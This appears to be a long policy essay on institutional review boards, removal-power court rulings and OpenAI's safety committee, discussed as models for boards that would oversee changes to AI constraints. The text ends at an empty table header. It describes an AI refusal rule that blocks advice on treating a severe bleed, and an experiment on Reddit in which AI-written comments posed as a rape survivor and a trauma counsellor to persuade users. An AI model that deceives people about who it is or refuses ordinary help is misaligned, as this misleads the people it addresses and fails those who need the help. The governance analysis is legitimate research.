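The Common Rule (45 CFR part 46; HHS, 2021) requires an institutional review board to have at least five members with varied backgrounds. At least one must be mainly a scientist, and at least one mainly a non-scientist. At least one must have no affiliation with the institution and no close relative there. A retired teacher from the town could count as both the non-scientist and the outsider, so four members of a five-person board can be the institution's own employees.

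To be approved, a study needs a majority vote of the members present at a meeting. A non-scientist must attend, but the member from outside the institution can be absent, as GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) points out. Members may not review a project in which they have a conflicting interest, except to answer the board's questions. The board can invite specialists to help, but they cannot vote.

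The board can approve a study, require changes to it or reject it. To approve a study, members must find, among other things, that the researchers have minimised the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and the value of the knowledge, and that participants will give informed consent. If members reject a study, they must explain why in writing and let the researcher respond. The board reviews riskier studies at least once a year and can send someone to watch researchers obtain consent. It can also suspend or end a study if researchers break its conditions or if participants suffer unexpected serious harm.

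Institutional review boards have binding authority, but their members have no tenure protection. The Common Rule sets no term lengths or grounds for removal. In practice the institution appoints the members, and it also supplies the board's staff. A university can therefore decline to reappoint the strictest members, even though it cannot overrule the board.

### Prior review of changes

Researchers must not change an approved plan until the board has reviewed and approved the change, unless the change removes an apparent immediate hazard to a participant. For example, a team testing a drug at 50 milligrams a day must wait for the board's approval before trying 75. If patients start fainting at 50, the team can stop the drug immediately.

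A researcher has to submit even small changes for approval, whereas nuclear plant owners can decide under 50.59 whether a change is small enough to make without it. To keep this manageable, the chair or one experienced member of the board can approve a minor change alone, though only the full board can reject one. The research regulation does not define "minor", but a board member, not the researcher, decides whether a change qualifies. This partly answers the question of who should decide which changes to an AI constraint are significant.

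Boards must also decide which studies need someone other than the researchers to confirm that nothing important has changed. In practice, many rely on the researchers' word. Of the 11 boards GAO examined, four of the five that belonged to an institution routinely visited research sites, but only two of the six independent boards did.

A similar rule for AI would need a carefully worded hazard exception, because loosening a constraint can sometimes remove a hazard, just as tightening one can. If a refusal rule stopped a model from explaining how to treat a severe bleed, the developer would have a good argument for relaxing it immediately. The board could allow this on condition that it reviews the change within a few days.

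An experiment on Reddit shows what can happen without the rule. From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a forum where people invite others to change their minds. They did not tell the users, and in some comments the AI posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. A university ethics committee had seen the plan and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible, but its advice was not binding. According to the forum's moderators, the researchers later switched from arguments based on general values to arguments tailored to each user's apparent age, sex and politics, without consulting the committee again. After a public outcry in April 2025, the researchers decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter review.

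### Veto-only power in practice

The Common Rule also lets university officials veto a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve a study without a board's approval.

In practice, the board can use its veto to require changes to a study, such as a clearer consent form or a lower dose. The researchers then decide whether the study is still worth doing. The FDA's advisory committees cannot attach such conditions to their votes. An AI review board with the same power as an institutional review board could tell the developer in the virology example that it would approve access for verified laboratories only if the developer limited the number of accounts at each.

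A review board can usually keep participants safe by blocking a new study, but blocking changes to an AI constraint does not help if the constraint is already too weak. The Common Rule partly addresses this problem by letting boards suspend research they have already approved. An AI board would need a similar power, such as suspending an earlier relaxation of a constraint when new evidence of misuse appears.

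### The death of Jesse Gelsinger, 1999

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of an inherited liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. In September 1999, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania infused a modified virus into his liver as part of a gene therapy trial, and he died four days later. The trial was testing safety, and nobody had expected it to cure him.

James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, had founded a company called Genovo, which paid for part of the institute's research in return for rights to its discoveries. Wilson and the university both owned shares in Genovo. A university committee had reviewed Wilson's position and accepted it with conditions, and the consent form mentioned the financial interests.

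The FDA found that the researchers had not properly reported serious side effects in earlier patients. Their consent form also left out the deaths of monkeys given similar viruses. Gelsinger's ammonia level had been above the trial's limit shortly before the infusion, though the researchers maintained that he was eligible. In 2005 the university paid about $517,000 to settle the government's claims, without admitting wrongdoing, and Wilson accepted restrictions on his research with people.

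The case became a standard example of institutional conflict of interest because the board belonged to a university that stood to profit from the research under review, though nobody has proved that money caused these failures. The Common Rule's ban on conflicts applies to individual members, but a member who owns no shares in a company may work for an institution that does. GAO confirmed in 2023 that neither the Common Rule nor the FDA's regulations require boards to manage institutional conflicts.

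Disclosing the university's financial interest in success did not solve the problem either, because Gelsinger still had no way to learn from it that monkeys had died. Similarly, the board could not respond to side effects that nobody reported to it, and its members had to defer to the researchers, much as the NRC's staff deferred to the owner of Davis-Besse.

### Commercial boards and the fictitious device

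One possible remedy is an outside board with no stake in the research. In 2008 and 2009, GAO investigators tested some outside boards with invented companies, forged credentials and a nonexistent medical device. Kutz (2009) described the results to a House subcommittee in *Human Subjects Research*.

The device was supposed to help women heal after surgery, and it matched several of the FDA's published examples of devices that pose a significant risk. The investigators sent the plan for a human trial to three independent boards, chosen because they seemed to require little initial paperwork. One board approved it unanimously after minor edits, and its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". Its members did not check a false claim that the FDA had already cleared the device, though a search of the FDA's public database would have shown no clearance.

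The other two boards asked questions that the investigators could not answer. One wanted the results of the animal tests the plan mentioned, and the other wanted the diagram the surgeon would use to record incisions. A member of one of these boards called the proposal the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

The investigators also created a fake board, with a website, a mailbox and advertisements that promised "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery. HHS registered the board and accepted it as the reviewer for the fake device company, which could then have applied for federal research money. HHS officials said they did not check whether the information in such applications was true.

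ProPublica identified the board that approved the device as Coast IRB, a Colorado company. Coast said it had thought its members' professional credentials were enough protection. It agreed to stop reviewing new studies of FDA-regulated products, and in April 2009 it announced that it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. The test shows that a commercial board could approve a dangerous study without checking its most important claim. Three boards are far too few to estimate how often commercial reviewers fail, and GAO did not send the plan to any university boards for comparison.

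### Market share, ownership and inspections

The role of independent boards has grown since then. GAO counted about 2,300 active boards in the United States in 2021, and only 2% were independent. But the share of investigational drug research that independent boards reviewed rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. The pandemic may have exaggerated the last part of that rise, because it disrupted research at universities and hospitals.

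In 2021, two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, reviewed about 92% of the drug research that went to independent boards, or roughly 44% of all the drug research in the data. Both grew by buying smaller boards. The trend towards a single board for each multi-site study has helped them, since they have the staff to deal with many sites at once.

Independent boards also tend to begin reviewing studies sooner. Four told GAO that they took about a week, while three boards at research institutions took three to eight weeks. The difference does not prove that independent boards are careless, because their members often meet weekly and are paid, while university boards depend largely on unpaid professors with other work to do. Some university boards also try to improve a study's design. Several people told GAO that private investment had made independent boards' staff better trained.

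Others feared that a company under pressure to make money would approve studies quickly to please its clients. The lawmakers who had requested the investigation agreed, and a statement from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2023) blamed private equity for worsening conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight. GAO was more cautious because it had little evidence on the quality of any board's decisions.

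Some boards try to separate reviews from sales by barring members from owning shares in the company, keeping sales staff out of meetings and preventing investors from seeing which studies are under review. These precautions are sensible, and an AI review board could copy them, but members still know that the company needs clients.

Inspections could reveal whether the precautions work, but regulators carry out few. From 2010 to 2021, the FDA inspected an average of 133 boards a year. The HHS Office for Human Research Protections completed about seven inspections a year, covering less than 1% of the boards it oversees. About 4% of FDA inspections ended in the most serious finding, compared with 7% of its inspections of independent boards. The HHS office carried out its first routine inspection of an independent board in 2022 and found violations.

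In a later review, the FDA found that independent boards handled about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it chose to inspect. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years. The HHS office told GAO in December 2025 that staff cuts had slowed its own improvements.

### When the reviewed party chooses its reviewer

Unlike a reactor owner, a drug company can choose a different review board. It can easily see how fast a board works and how many changes the board demands, but it gains little from protection that participants will never notice. Competition between boards therefore rewards speed and leniency much more reliably than it rewards care.

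Clients who choose their own board can also hide a refusal by taking the study to another one. The Common Rule requires approval from "an IRB", which need not be the first to review the study. In 2002 the FDA considered making companies tell each board about earlier reviews of the same study, but it dropped the idea in 2006 after finding little evidence that companies shopped for lenient boards. Such evidence would be hard to find because nobody has to record the attempts.

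If each board has a one-in-three chance of approving a bad study, and the boards decide independently, a company that can try three of them has a chance of 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, of getting at least one approval. Participants would see only that approval, so they could not tell whether the study had passed its first review or two boards had already refused it.

Federal agencies have partly closed this gap for the research they fund. Since 2020, most of these studies have had to use a single board if they run at more than one American site. The agency either names the board or accepts the lead institution's proposal, which gives someone other than the researcher a say in the choice. But one lenient board can now decide for every site, with no second board to notice a mistake. The same concern applies to the outside assessors that AI companies pay. An AI regulator could avoid much of the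 problem by assigning reviewers itself and requiring developers to disclose every earlier refusal.

### Delay, inconsistency and unproven benefit

Many researchers have the opposite complaint, that boards delay harmless studies without protecting anyone. The best-known evidence is a 2006 paper by Lee Green and colleagues about getting approval for an observational study of health care at 43 Veterans Affairs sites. One board exempted the study from review, ten used a faster procedure, 31 required a full review, and one rejected the study as too risky. The research team spent about 4,680 hours over 19 months on approvals. Local conditions might justify some differences between boards, but hardly a range from exemption to rejection.

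Critics also point to a Michigan project that used a simple checklist to prevent catheter infections in intensive care. Infections fell by up to two-thirds. Johns Hopkins University, which ran the study, had judged that the project did not need full review. In 2007 the HHS office disagreed, and the researchers stopped collecting data until the office relented early the next year. Regulators caused this delay, not a board, but such cases give boards a reason to be cautious about everything.

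Social scientists argue that rules written for medicine suit their work badly. *EthicAlly* (2025), a paper on an AI tool that advises researchers about ethics, summarises their objections, including that many boards are poorly prepared to judge interviews and fieldwork. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that approval has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers. They would keep the review before a study starts and add another afterwards. An AI board could likewise check, some months after loosening a constraint, whether the developer's predictions about misuse came true.

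The law professor Carl Schneider goes further in *The Censor's Hand* (2015), arguing that the whole system does more harm than good. Defenders of the boards reply that nobody can count the harm that review prevents, because researchers who expect questions will drop their worst ideas before submitting them. They also point out that the revised Common Rule answered some complaints by exempting more low-risk research and ending annual review for many studies. The deterrence argument is plausible, and Tuskegee is a strong reason not to rely on researchers' consciences alone. But the deterrence argument would justify almost any amount of review, so it doesn't establish whether the present amount is right.

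Both sides lack evidence about how well boards protect people. GAO found that neither federal agency had assessed this, partly because there is no accepted way to measure it. Experts also disagree about what a correct decision looks like. Between 2004 and 2009, researchers at 22 American sites assigned premature babies to higher or lower oxygen levels, all within the accepted range. The babies on lower oxygen had less eye disease but died more often. In 2013 the HHS office found that the board at the lead site had approved consent forms that left out foreseeable risks. Leaders of the National Institutes of Health publicly defended the study, and the office suspended its action against the site.

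GAO suggested using mock studies, peer audits and surveys of participants to measure how well boards work. HHS held meetings about these ideas but had not adopted a new measure when GAO closed the recommendation. A new AI board could start with mock proposals. Someone outside the board could occasionally submit one with a known flaw, such as a safety evaluation that leaves out the failed runs, and publish how often reviewers found the flaw.

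### Reviewing AI research at Stanford

The Common Rule covers little AI research, because it applies to research on people and many boards do not count work on an algorithm as research on people. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of about 689,000 users to see whether other people's moods affected their own. Cornell University's board decided that it did not need to review the Cornell researchers' work, because Facebook had run the experiment itself. Even when a board has jurisdiction, under the rule it is not supposed to consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", which include most of the dangers that AI safety constraints address.

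Stanford University created its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to fill the gap. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the process. Researchers who apply for money from the university's AI institute must submit a statement of their project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They must also propose general principles for reducing those risks and explain how their project's design applies them. The review's designers added this second requirement because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue it was unlikely.

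The institute first selects the proposals it wants to fund. At least two members of a faculty panel then read each one and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel, drawn from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology, meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. Some researchers receive comments and can proceed, while others must reply, sometimes more than once. The first comments are anonymous so that professors can criticise colleagues without damaging relationships. The institute releases no money until the review is complete.

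Researchers cannot skip the panel's review or choose a friendlier panel, but the panel only advises the institute, which insisted on keeping the final decision. Stanford HAI's 2025 call for proposals, *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants*, lists the panel's recommendations as one of several selection criteria.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for replies on all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, and it eventually supported all 41. One team was developing a way to detect stress at work, which an employer could use to spy on staff. After two rounds of discussion, the team agreed to explain the privacy protections in every paper it published, hoping others would copy them. This modest commitment would not stop a company from building the same sensor without the protections.

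The lead researchers of 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the process again, and 58% felt that it had influenced their design. Because so few people answered, Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives a wide 95% confidence interval for the second figure, from 37% to 77%. Bernstein and colleagues also acknowledge that some people applied for the grants because of the review, and that they did not measure attitudes beforehand. The survey is good evidence that researchers will tolerate such a process, but it cannot establish that the process made their work safer.

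By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Reviewers or applicants raised bias in 80% of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. One team that wanted to predict which new chemicals would be toxic realised while writing its statement that someone could use the tool to design poisons. The panel asked for stronger precautions. The researchers consulted officials, companies and other scientists, but found the existing guidance inadequate. They went back to the panel, which began developing its own guidance on the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

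The Stanford panel has less control over changes than an IRB does. An IRB must approve a new design before researchers use it, while the panel reviews projects again only once a year, through their grant reports. The panel also loses its leverage once the institute has paid. A frontier developer does not depend on university grants, so a similar board would have to control something the company needs, such as computing time for a training run or permission to launch.

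### Later proposals for AI

AI conferences have tried reviewing ethics at the end of a project. NeurIPS, one of the largest, introduced ethics guidelines in 2021. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that NeurIPS accepted several papers conditionally that year and rejected one on ethical grounds. Another conference, ICLR, screened 190 papers with ethics flags in 2023. Earlier studies looked at single rounds of review, so *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* follows flagged work through later resubmissions. Resubmissions matter because researchers who dislike one conference's objections can send their paper to another, much as a drug company can try a second board.

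*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites IRBs as a precedent for boards that could veto the transfer or deployment of AI research for military or other abusive uses. The boards would not control inquiry or publication, and they could use the veto only in specific circumstances, such as a credible risk of military use or a breach of international law. Researchers could appeal. People from the communities at risk would have as much power on the board as technical experts, giving outsiders far more weight than the single seat the Common Rule guarantees them.

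The proposal includes a simple mathematical model. When n people or organisations share responsibility and each coordinates with probability α, the model puts the enforceable share of that responsibility at αⁿ⁻¹/n. With the default values of six actors and α = 0.95, this is about 13%. With a veto, the model sets the share at 100%. It therefore assumes that a board with a veto will always use it well, which is in doubt. Coast IRB had a veto over the fictitious device and voted unanimously to approve it. A more realistic model would replace the 100% with the chance that members notice the danger and are willing to lose the client by refusing.

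## Dismissals of US commissioners and vaccine advisers, 2025–2026

A board member who refuses to approve something can be dismissed, as well as lose the client. Tenure protection is meant to prevent such dismissals. From early 2025, President Trump tested that protection by dismissing dozens of officials whom the law allowed him to remove only for stated causes. His health secretary also replaced an entire committee of vaccine advisers, who had no such protection. The resulting lawsuits have narrowed the ways Congress could create an independent AI review board.

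### The rule from 1935

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American competition and consumer protection law. It has five commissioners with staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. Its founding statute of 1914 allowed the president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, in 1933 because he wanted someone more sympathetic to the New Deal. Humphrey sued but died during the case, so his estate pursued the claim for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the limit on removing commissioners. Nine years earlier, in a case about a dismissed postmaster, it had said that presidents must be able to remove executive officers. The justices distinguished the FTC by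 describing its work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", with no share in executive power.

Congress later created dozens of agencies on the same pattern, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 2020 the Court refused to extend the rule to an agency with a single director, but it left the protection of multimember commissions in place.

### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of any of the three statutory faults. Bedoya later resigned, but Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*.

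Chief Justice John Roberts began with the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. No president can carry out the laws alone, so Congress creates officers to help. Roberts reasoned that these officers exercise the president's power and must therefore answer to the president, who can hold them to account only if free to dismiss them. He argued that the first Congress had accepted this in 1789, when it set up the first government departments. If removal is part of a power the Constitution gives the president, Congress cannot restrict it by statute.

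Roberts then identified three things the FTC does that count as executive:

- it writes rules that have the force of law;
- it investigates companies and decides cases against them in its own proceedings;
- it sues in federal court on behalf of the United States.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes a more general test from the opinion, under which an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. A federal board that could stop an AI developer from loosening a constraint would almost certainly fit that description. Limiting the board to a veto would not change this, because a veto also binds the developer.

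The Court did not decide how far its rule extends. Roberts acknowledged that some bodies Congress creates have no executive power, and cited an earlier case that distinguished investigating and informing from enforcing the law. He also left open whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised tribunals, such as the Tax Court, from dismissal.

The majority also did not rule on lower-ranking officers and career civil servants, though the law firm Jones Day (2026) thinks the decision invites arguments that the president may remove them too. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of the majority's language is "exceptionally broad". This matters for a review board because its technical staff would probably be civil servants. Earlier in 2026, the administration had moved to strip the normal protections against dismissal from tens of thousands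 more government jobs.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who wrote the dissent, pointed out that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had accepted commissions whose members were protected from it. She also argued that other safeguards depend on tenure protection. A president can evade a limit on the number of commissioners from one party by firing every commissioner from the other, and a long fixed term offers little protection if the president can end it at any time. When the Court ruled, the FTC had two commissioners left, both Republicans.

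In her dissent, Sotomayor listed agencies that the ruling is likely to affect, including the NRC and the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters. A dissent does not make law, but if she is right about the Chemical Safety Board, the exception for bodies that only investigate may be small.

### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, five justices let Lisa Cook stay on as a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, while her lawsuit continues. Trump had tried to remove her in August 2025 over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Roberts also wrote this opinion.

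Federal Reserve governors serve for 14 years unless the president removes them "for cause". The majority held that Trump had to tell Cook what the evidence was and let her respond, and that he had not done so. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Court also held that "cause" must imply unfitness for the post, and that wanting a more congenial governor is not enough. It has not decided whether the allegations against Cook, if true, would qualify as cause.

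The majority upheld the limit on removal because of the Federal Reserve's historical predecessors. The first Congress set up a national bank whose directors answered only to private stockholders, and the Second Bank of the United States was similarly independent. Roberts concluded that the founders wanted to protect monetary policy from political interference and that the Federal Reserve continues this tradition.

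Majone's point about credible commitment could support independence for an AI board as it does for a central bank, because a president might want a constraint loosened so that an American company can launch a model sooner. But the Court relied on history. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that it may look for a founding-era precedent in later cases too, and no safety regulator of the 1790s is an obvious precedent for an AI board.

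Lawyers for an AI board could still argue that the principle should reach beyond money, and Sotomayor asked why it should stop there. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Slaughter* and dissented in *Cook*, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. A later Court could resolve it by ending the Federal Reserve's exception instead of widening it. Congress could try to put an AI board inside the Federal Reserve, but the dissent in *Slaughter* noted that nobody knows what happens to the exception if the bank takes on functions its predecessors never had.

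### The dismissal of Christopher Hanson

A year before these rulings, on 13 June 2025, the White House personnel office sent NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democrat, a note dismissing him immediately, as Behr (2025) reported in *White House fires NRC commissioner*. The Senate had confirmed him in 2024 for another term, which ran until 2029. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

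Hanson said that Trump had removed him without cause and contrary to law. That was a good argument under *Humphrey's Executor*, but it is very weak after *Slaughter*. The NRC issues licences, writes binding rules and fines companies, so its powers closely resemble the FTC's.

A White House spokeswoman explained Hanson's dismissal by saying that organisations are more effective "when leaders are rowing in the same direction". That is a reasonable way to run a department, but Congress put members of both parties on the NRC so that they could disagree. The dismissal came three weeks after the executive order directing the NRC to speed up licensing. There is no public evidence that Trump fired Hanson over a particular reactor, but the remaining commissioners now know that they could lose their jobs over a vote the White House dislikes.

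The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body that wants more reactors built, also objected, warning that arbitrary removals create regulatory uncertainty and could delay new reactors. Reactor owners plan decades ahead, so a lenient decision is worth less to them if the next president's appointees can reverse it. AI developers plan over shorter periods, so they may care less about this risk.

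### The case for removal at will

When a protected commission makes a serious mistake, voters cannot dismiss its members, and the president can truthfully deny responsibility. Roberts argued that under a single accountable president, people know whom to thank, blame and fire. Caruso (2026) objects in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* that protected commissioners could set policy, enforce it and judge disputes about it without a meaningful check. If an AI board wrongly approved a change that led to thousands of deaths, it would be hard to justify to the survivors why no elected official had been in charge.

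Letting a president remove commissioners at will can also remedy capture. In a concurring opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch described Humphrey as a former congressman whose main qualifications seem to have been party loyalty and close connections with lumber companies, which an FTC investigation had embarrassed. Favouring an industry is not obviously inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, so tenure protection could keep a captured commissioner in office for seven years. A new president who can dismiss commissioners at will could remove them all at once, though their successors would need Senate consent.

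Roberts added that commissions insulated from the president are still subject to politics because they tend to depend more on Congress, which controls their budgets and can summon their members to hearings. He cited a 2001 article that Justice Elena Kagan, one of the dissenters, wrote as a professor. Gorsuch also argued that policymaking nearly always involves trade-offs between competing values, even when technical experts do it. Majone and Tucker largely accepted this objection, and it is a serious one for a board that must weigh medical research against a small chance of catastrophe.

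Sotomayor replied that presidents already had plenty of influence over the FTC. They chose its chair, shaped its budget and could remove members for misconduct, and its priorities changed with each administration. She also saw accountability to the president as only one of several values, along with stability and impartiality.

Elections are also hard to rely on, because a vote for president covers hundreds of issues and a second-term president cannot run again. A threat of dismissal can also change a decision without leaving any record, so voters may never know to blame the president. Removal at will therefore helps elected leaders set goals and clear out a captured board, but it is poorly suited to making a president keep a promise that has become inconvenient. The majority in *Cook* accepted this point for interest rates.

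### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines since 1964. The CDC may reject the committee's recommendations, but those it adopts have legal effects. According to Medical Economics (2026), the CDC's vaccine schedules determine which vaccines private insurers must cover at no cost to patients. They also affect coverage under veterans' benefits, a federal programme that supplies vaccines for children, and Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

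In May 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children without consulting the vaccine advisory committee. On 9 June he dismissed all 17 members, saying that persistent conflicts of interest had compromised the committee. Removal at will is a risky remedy for capture, because the official who alleges capture also chooses the replacements.

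Kennedy named the first new members two days later and added others in September and January. In his *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Judge Brian Murphy (2026) found that the government had skipped the rigorous screening it had used for decades. Kennedy also removed representatives of medical organisations from the working groups that study the evidence and draft recommendations, calling the organisations special interest groups.

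The new committee voted for three changes that Murphy later reviewed:

- in June 2025, to remove thimerosal, a preservative, from flu vaccines;
- in September, to replace routine COVID vaccination with individual decisions between patients and health workers;
- in December, by 8 votes to 3, to leave hepatitis B vaccination of newborns to individual decisions if the mother tests negative for the virus.

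The CDC adopted all three. In January 2026, the health department bypassed even the new committee and reduced the number of vaccines the CDC routinely recommends for children from 17 to 11. It acted on the advice of three senior officials from other health agencies and after discussions with officials from Japan, Germany and Denmark.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued in July 2025 and widened their case as the changes continued. They relied partly on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires the government to balance the membership of its advisory panels. On 16 March 2026, Judge Murphy ruled that the groups were likely to win their challenges to both the new committee and the January schedule. He suspended the schedule, the committee's votes and 13 appointments. He considered some of the new members "distinctly unqualified" for a committee of vaccine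 experts.

This was a preliminary order, and the government appealed only the part about the 13 members. In their *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, its lawyers, Woodward and Zorn (2026), complained that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". At the hearing on 6 October, they argued that Kennedy could not rebuild the committee because the courts might block any new members too. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that some of the appeal judges also had doubts about the order. Chief Judge David Barron said the order did not explain why the law allowed Murphy to block the appointees. The appeal court had apparently not ruled by early December.

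The lawsuit has undone the January cuts for now, but it has not restored a working committee. The 17 former members did not return. By the October hearing, the committee had not met since the March ruling and had cancelled two meetings, so it could not issue any new recommendations, including on flu shots. The balance requirement limits whom an official may appoint but gives little help to members the official has already dismissed.

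Giving advice more legal force could weaken even that limit. In an *Electronic Order* (Murphy, 2026) issued a few weeks before the ruling, the judge asked both sides whether the advisory committee law covered the vaccine committee. He cited a 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court said that a similar panel on preventive medicine had stopped being an advisory committee in 2010, when Congress made its recommendations binding. Both sides in the vaccine case agreed that the law applied, so Murphy could proceed. If a future AI board's "advice" automatically bound developers, the balance requirement might no longer apply to the board, and its members might count as exercising executive power.

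### Substitutes for tenure protection

If a federal AI board can bind developers, Congress can probably no longer protect its members from dismissal by the president. If the board only advises, *Slaughter* may still allow Congress to protect them by statute, but no court has confirmed this. Without such a statute, whoever appoints the advisers can usually dismiss them all. The Congressional Research Service describes several tools Congress still has, each with a drawback.

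Congress could set a high quorum (the number of members who must be present for a board to act). The NRC has five seats and a quorum of three, so a president whose party holds three seats could fire the other two members and the commission could continue. With a quorum of four, the same dismissals would stop all business until the Senate confirmed someone new. However, a president who wanted the board to do nothing could then fire two members, and ordinary vacancies could have the same effect.

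A supermajority rule might require four votes out of five, which would normally include at least one from outside the president's party. The statute would have to fix the number at four, because if it required four-fifths of the members in office and only three members remained, those three could meet it alone. Even with a fixed number, a president could fill an opposition seat with a sympathetic independent, which party limits do not prevent. The rule would also let two members block a necessary change.

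The effect of either rule depends on what happens when the board cannot act. If developers need the board's approval to loosen a constraint, an empty board leaves every constraint in place, and both the developers and the president have a reason to fill the seats. If changes take effect unless the board objects, emptying the board removes the check. Requiring approval is safer, but it prevents anyone from correcting a harmful refusal rule while the board cannot act. An exception for urgent hazards, like the one in the rules for research on people, would reduce this problem.

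Senate confirmation does not prevent dismissals, but it makes replacement slower and more public. Kennedy could name new vaccine advisers within two days because they did not need the Senate's consent. But a Senate controlled by the president's party may approve almost anyone, and any Senate can be slow. When Trump fired Hanson, the NRC was also about to lose its chairman unless the Senate acted on the chairman's renomination within about two weeks, according to Utility Dive's *Trump’s NRC firing raises alarms at pro-nuclear and watchdog groups alike*. Losing both would have left three commissioners, the minimum for a quorum.

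Procedural duties work even when every member is loyal to the president. Congress could require the board to publish the evidence for each decision, invite comments and answer written objections from its staff, and courts could set aside decisions that ignored these steps. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules of this kind. But these rules slow the tightening of constraints as much as the loosening, and a board can follow every step and still reach the decision the president wants. Enforcement also takes time. Murphy's ruling came nine months after Kennedy dismissed the vaccine advisers.

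Congress could also write the most important constraints into law and leave the board less discretion, but this would bring back the rigidity that boards are supposed to avoid. Congress could do this more easily when it creates the board than afterward. Gorsuch warned that presidents will probably veto attempts to take back powers they already control, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both Houses.

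Some states could still set up boards whose members have real tenure protection, because *Slaughter* concerns the powers of the US president, and state constitutions govern the removal of state officials. But a state board might have little control over a developer based elsewhere, Congress could override the state's law, and a state that relies on a few large AI companies for tax revenue might not want to upset them.

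The remaining possibility is a board outside government. Roberts mentioned Georgetown University and the Boy Scouts as organisations that Congress chartered without giving them executive power. A contract or trust could give a private board's members secure terms, and no president could dismiss them. But calling a body private does not protect its members from dismissal if it uses public power. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the removal protection for members of the board that oversees company auditors, although Congress had set it up as a nonprofit corporation. A truly private board would have only the authority developers agreed to give it, and a developer that wrote the agreement might keep the right to change it.

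## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has a Safety and Security Committee that can stop it from releasing a model. OpenAI has agreed to notify California's attorney general before making any material change to that authority. The committee's members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, so it is less independent than a panel of outside experts would be. OpenAI publishes very little about the committee's work.

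### From May 2024 to the agreement with California

OpenAI's board created the committee on 28 May 2024, two weeks after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. They had led the team that studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and Leike said publicly that OpenAI had prioritized products over safety. The committee initially had little independence. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member, and the committee's main task was to review OpenAI's safeguards within 90 days and make recommendations to the full board.

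In September 2024 OpenAI's board turned the Safety and Security Committee into a standing oversight committee that did not include Sam Altman. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The committee could now delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's safety concerns. But this authority came from a board resolution, which the board could amend.

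The committee gained some legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. Until then, OpenAI's nonprofit had controlled a company that capped its investors' profits. OpenAI wanted to drop the cap and turn that company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities and could have challenged the plan in court, which gave them bargaining power. After about a year and a half of investigation and negotiation, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he had won concessions to ensure "safety will be prioritized" (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). In return, he agreed not to object to the plan.

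### What the agreement gives the committee

The terms are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which both sides signed that October. Delaware obtained similar ones.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | What the agreement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
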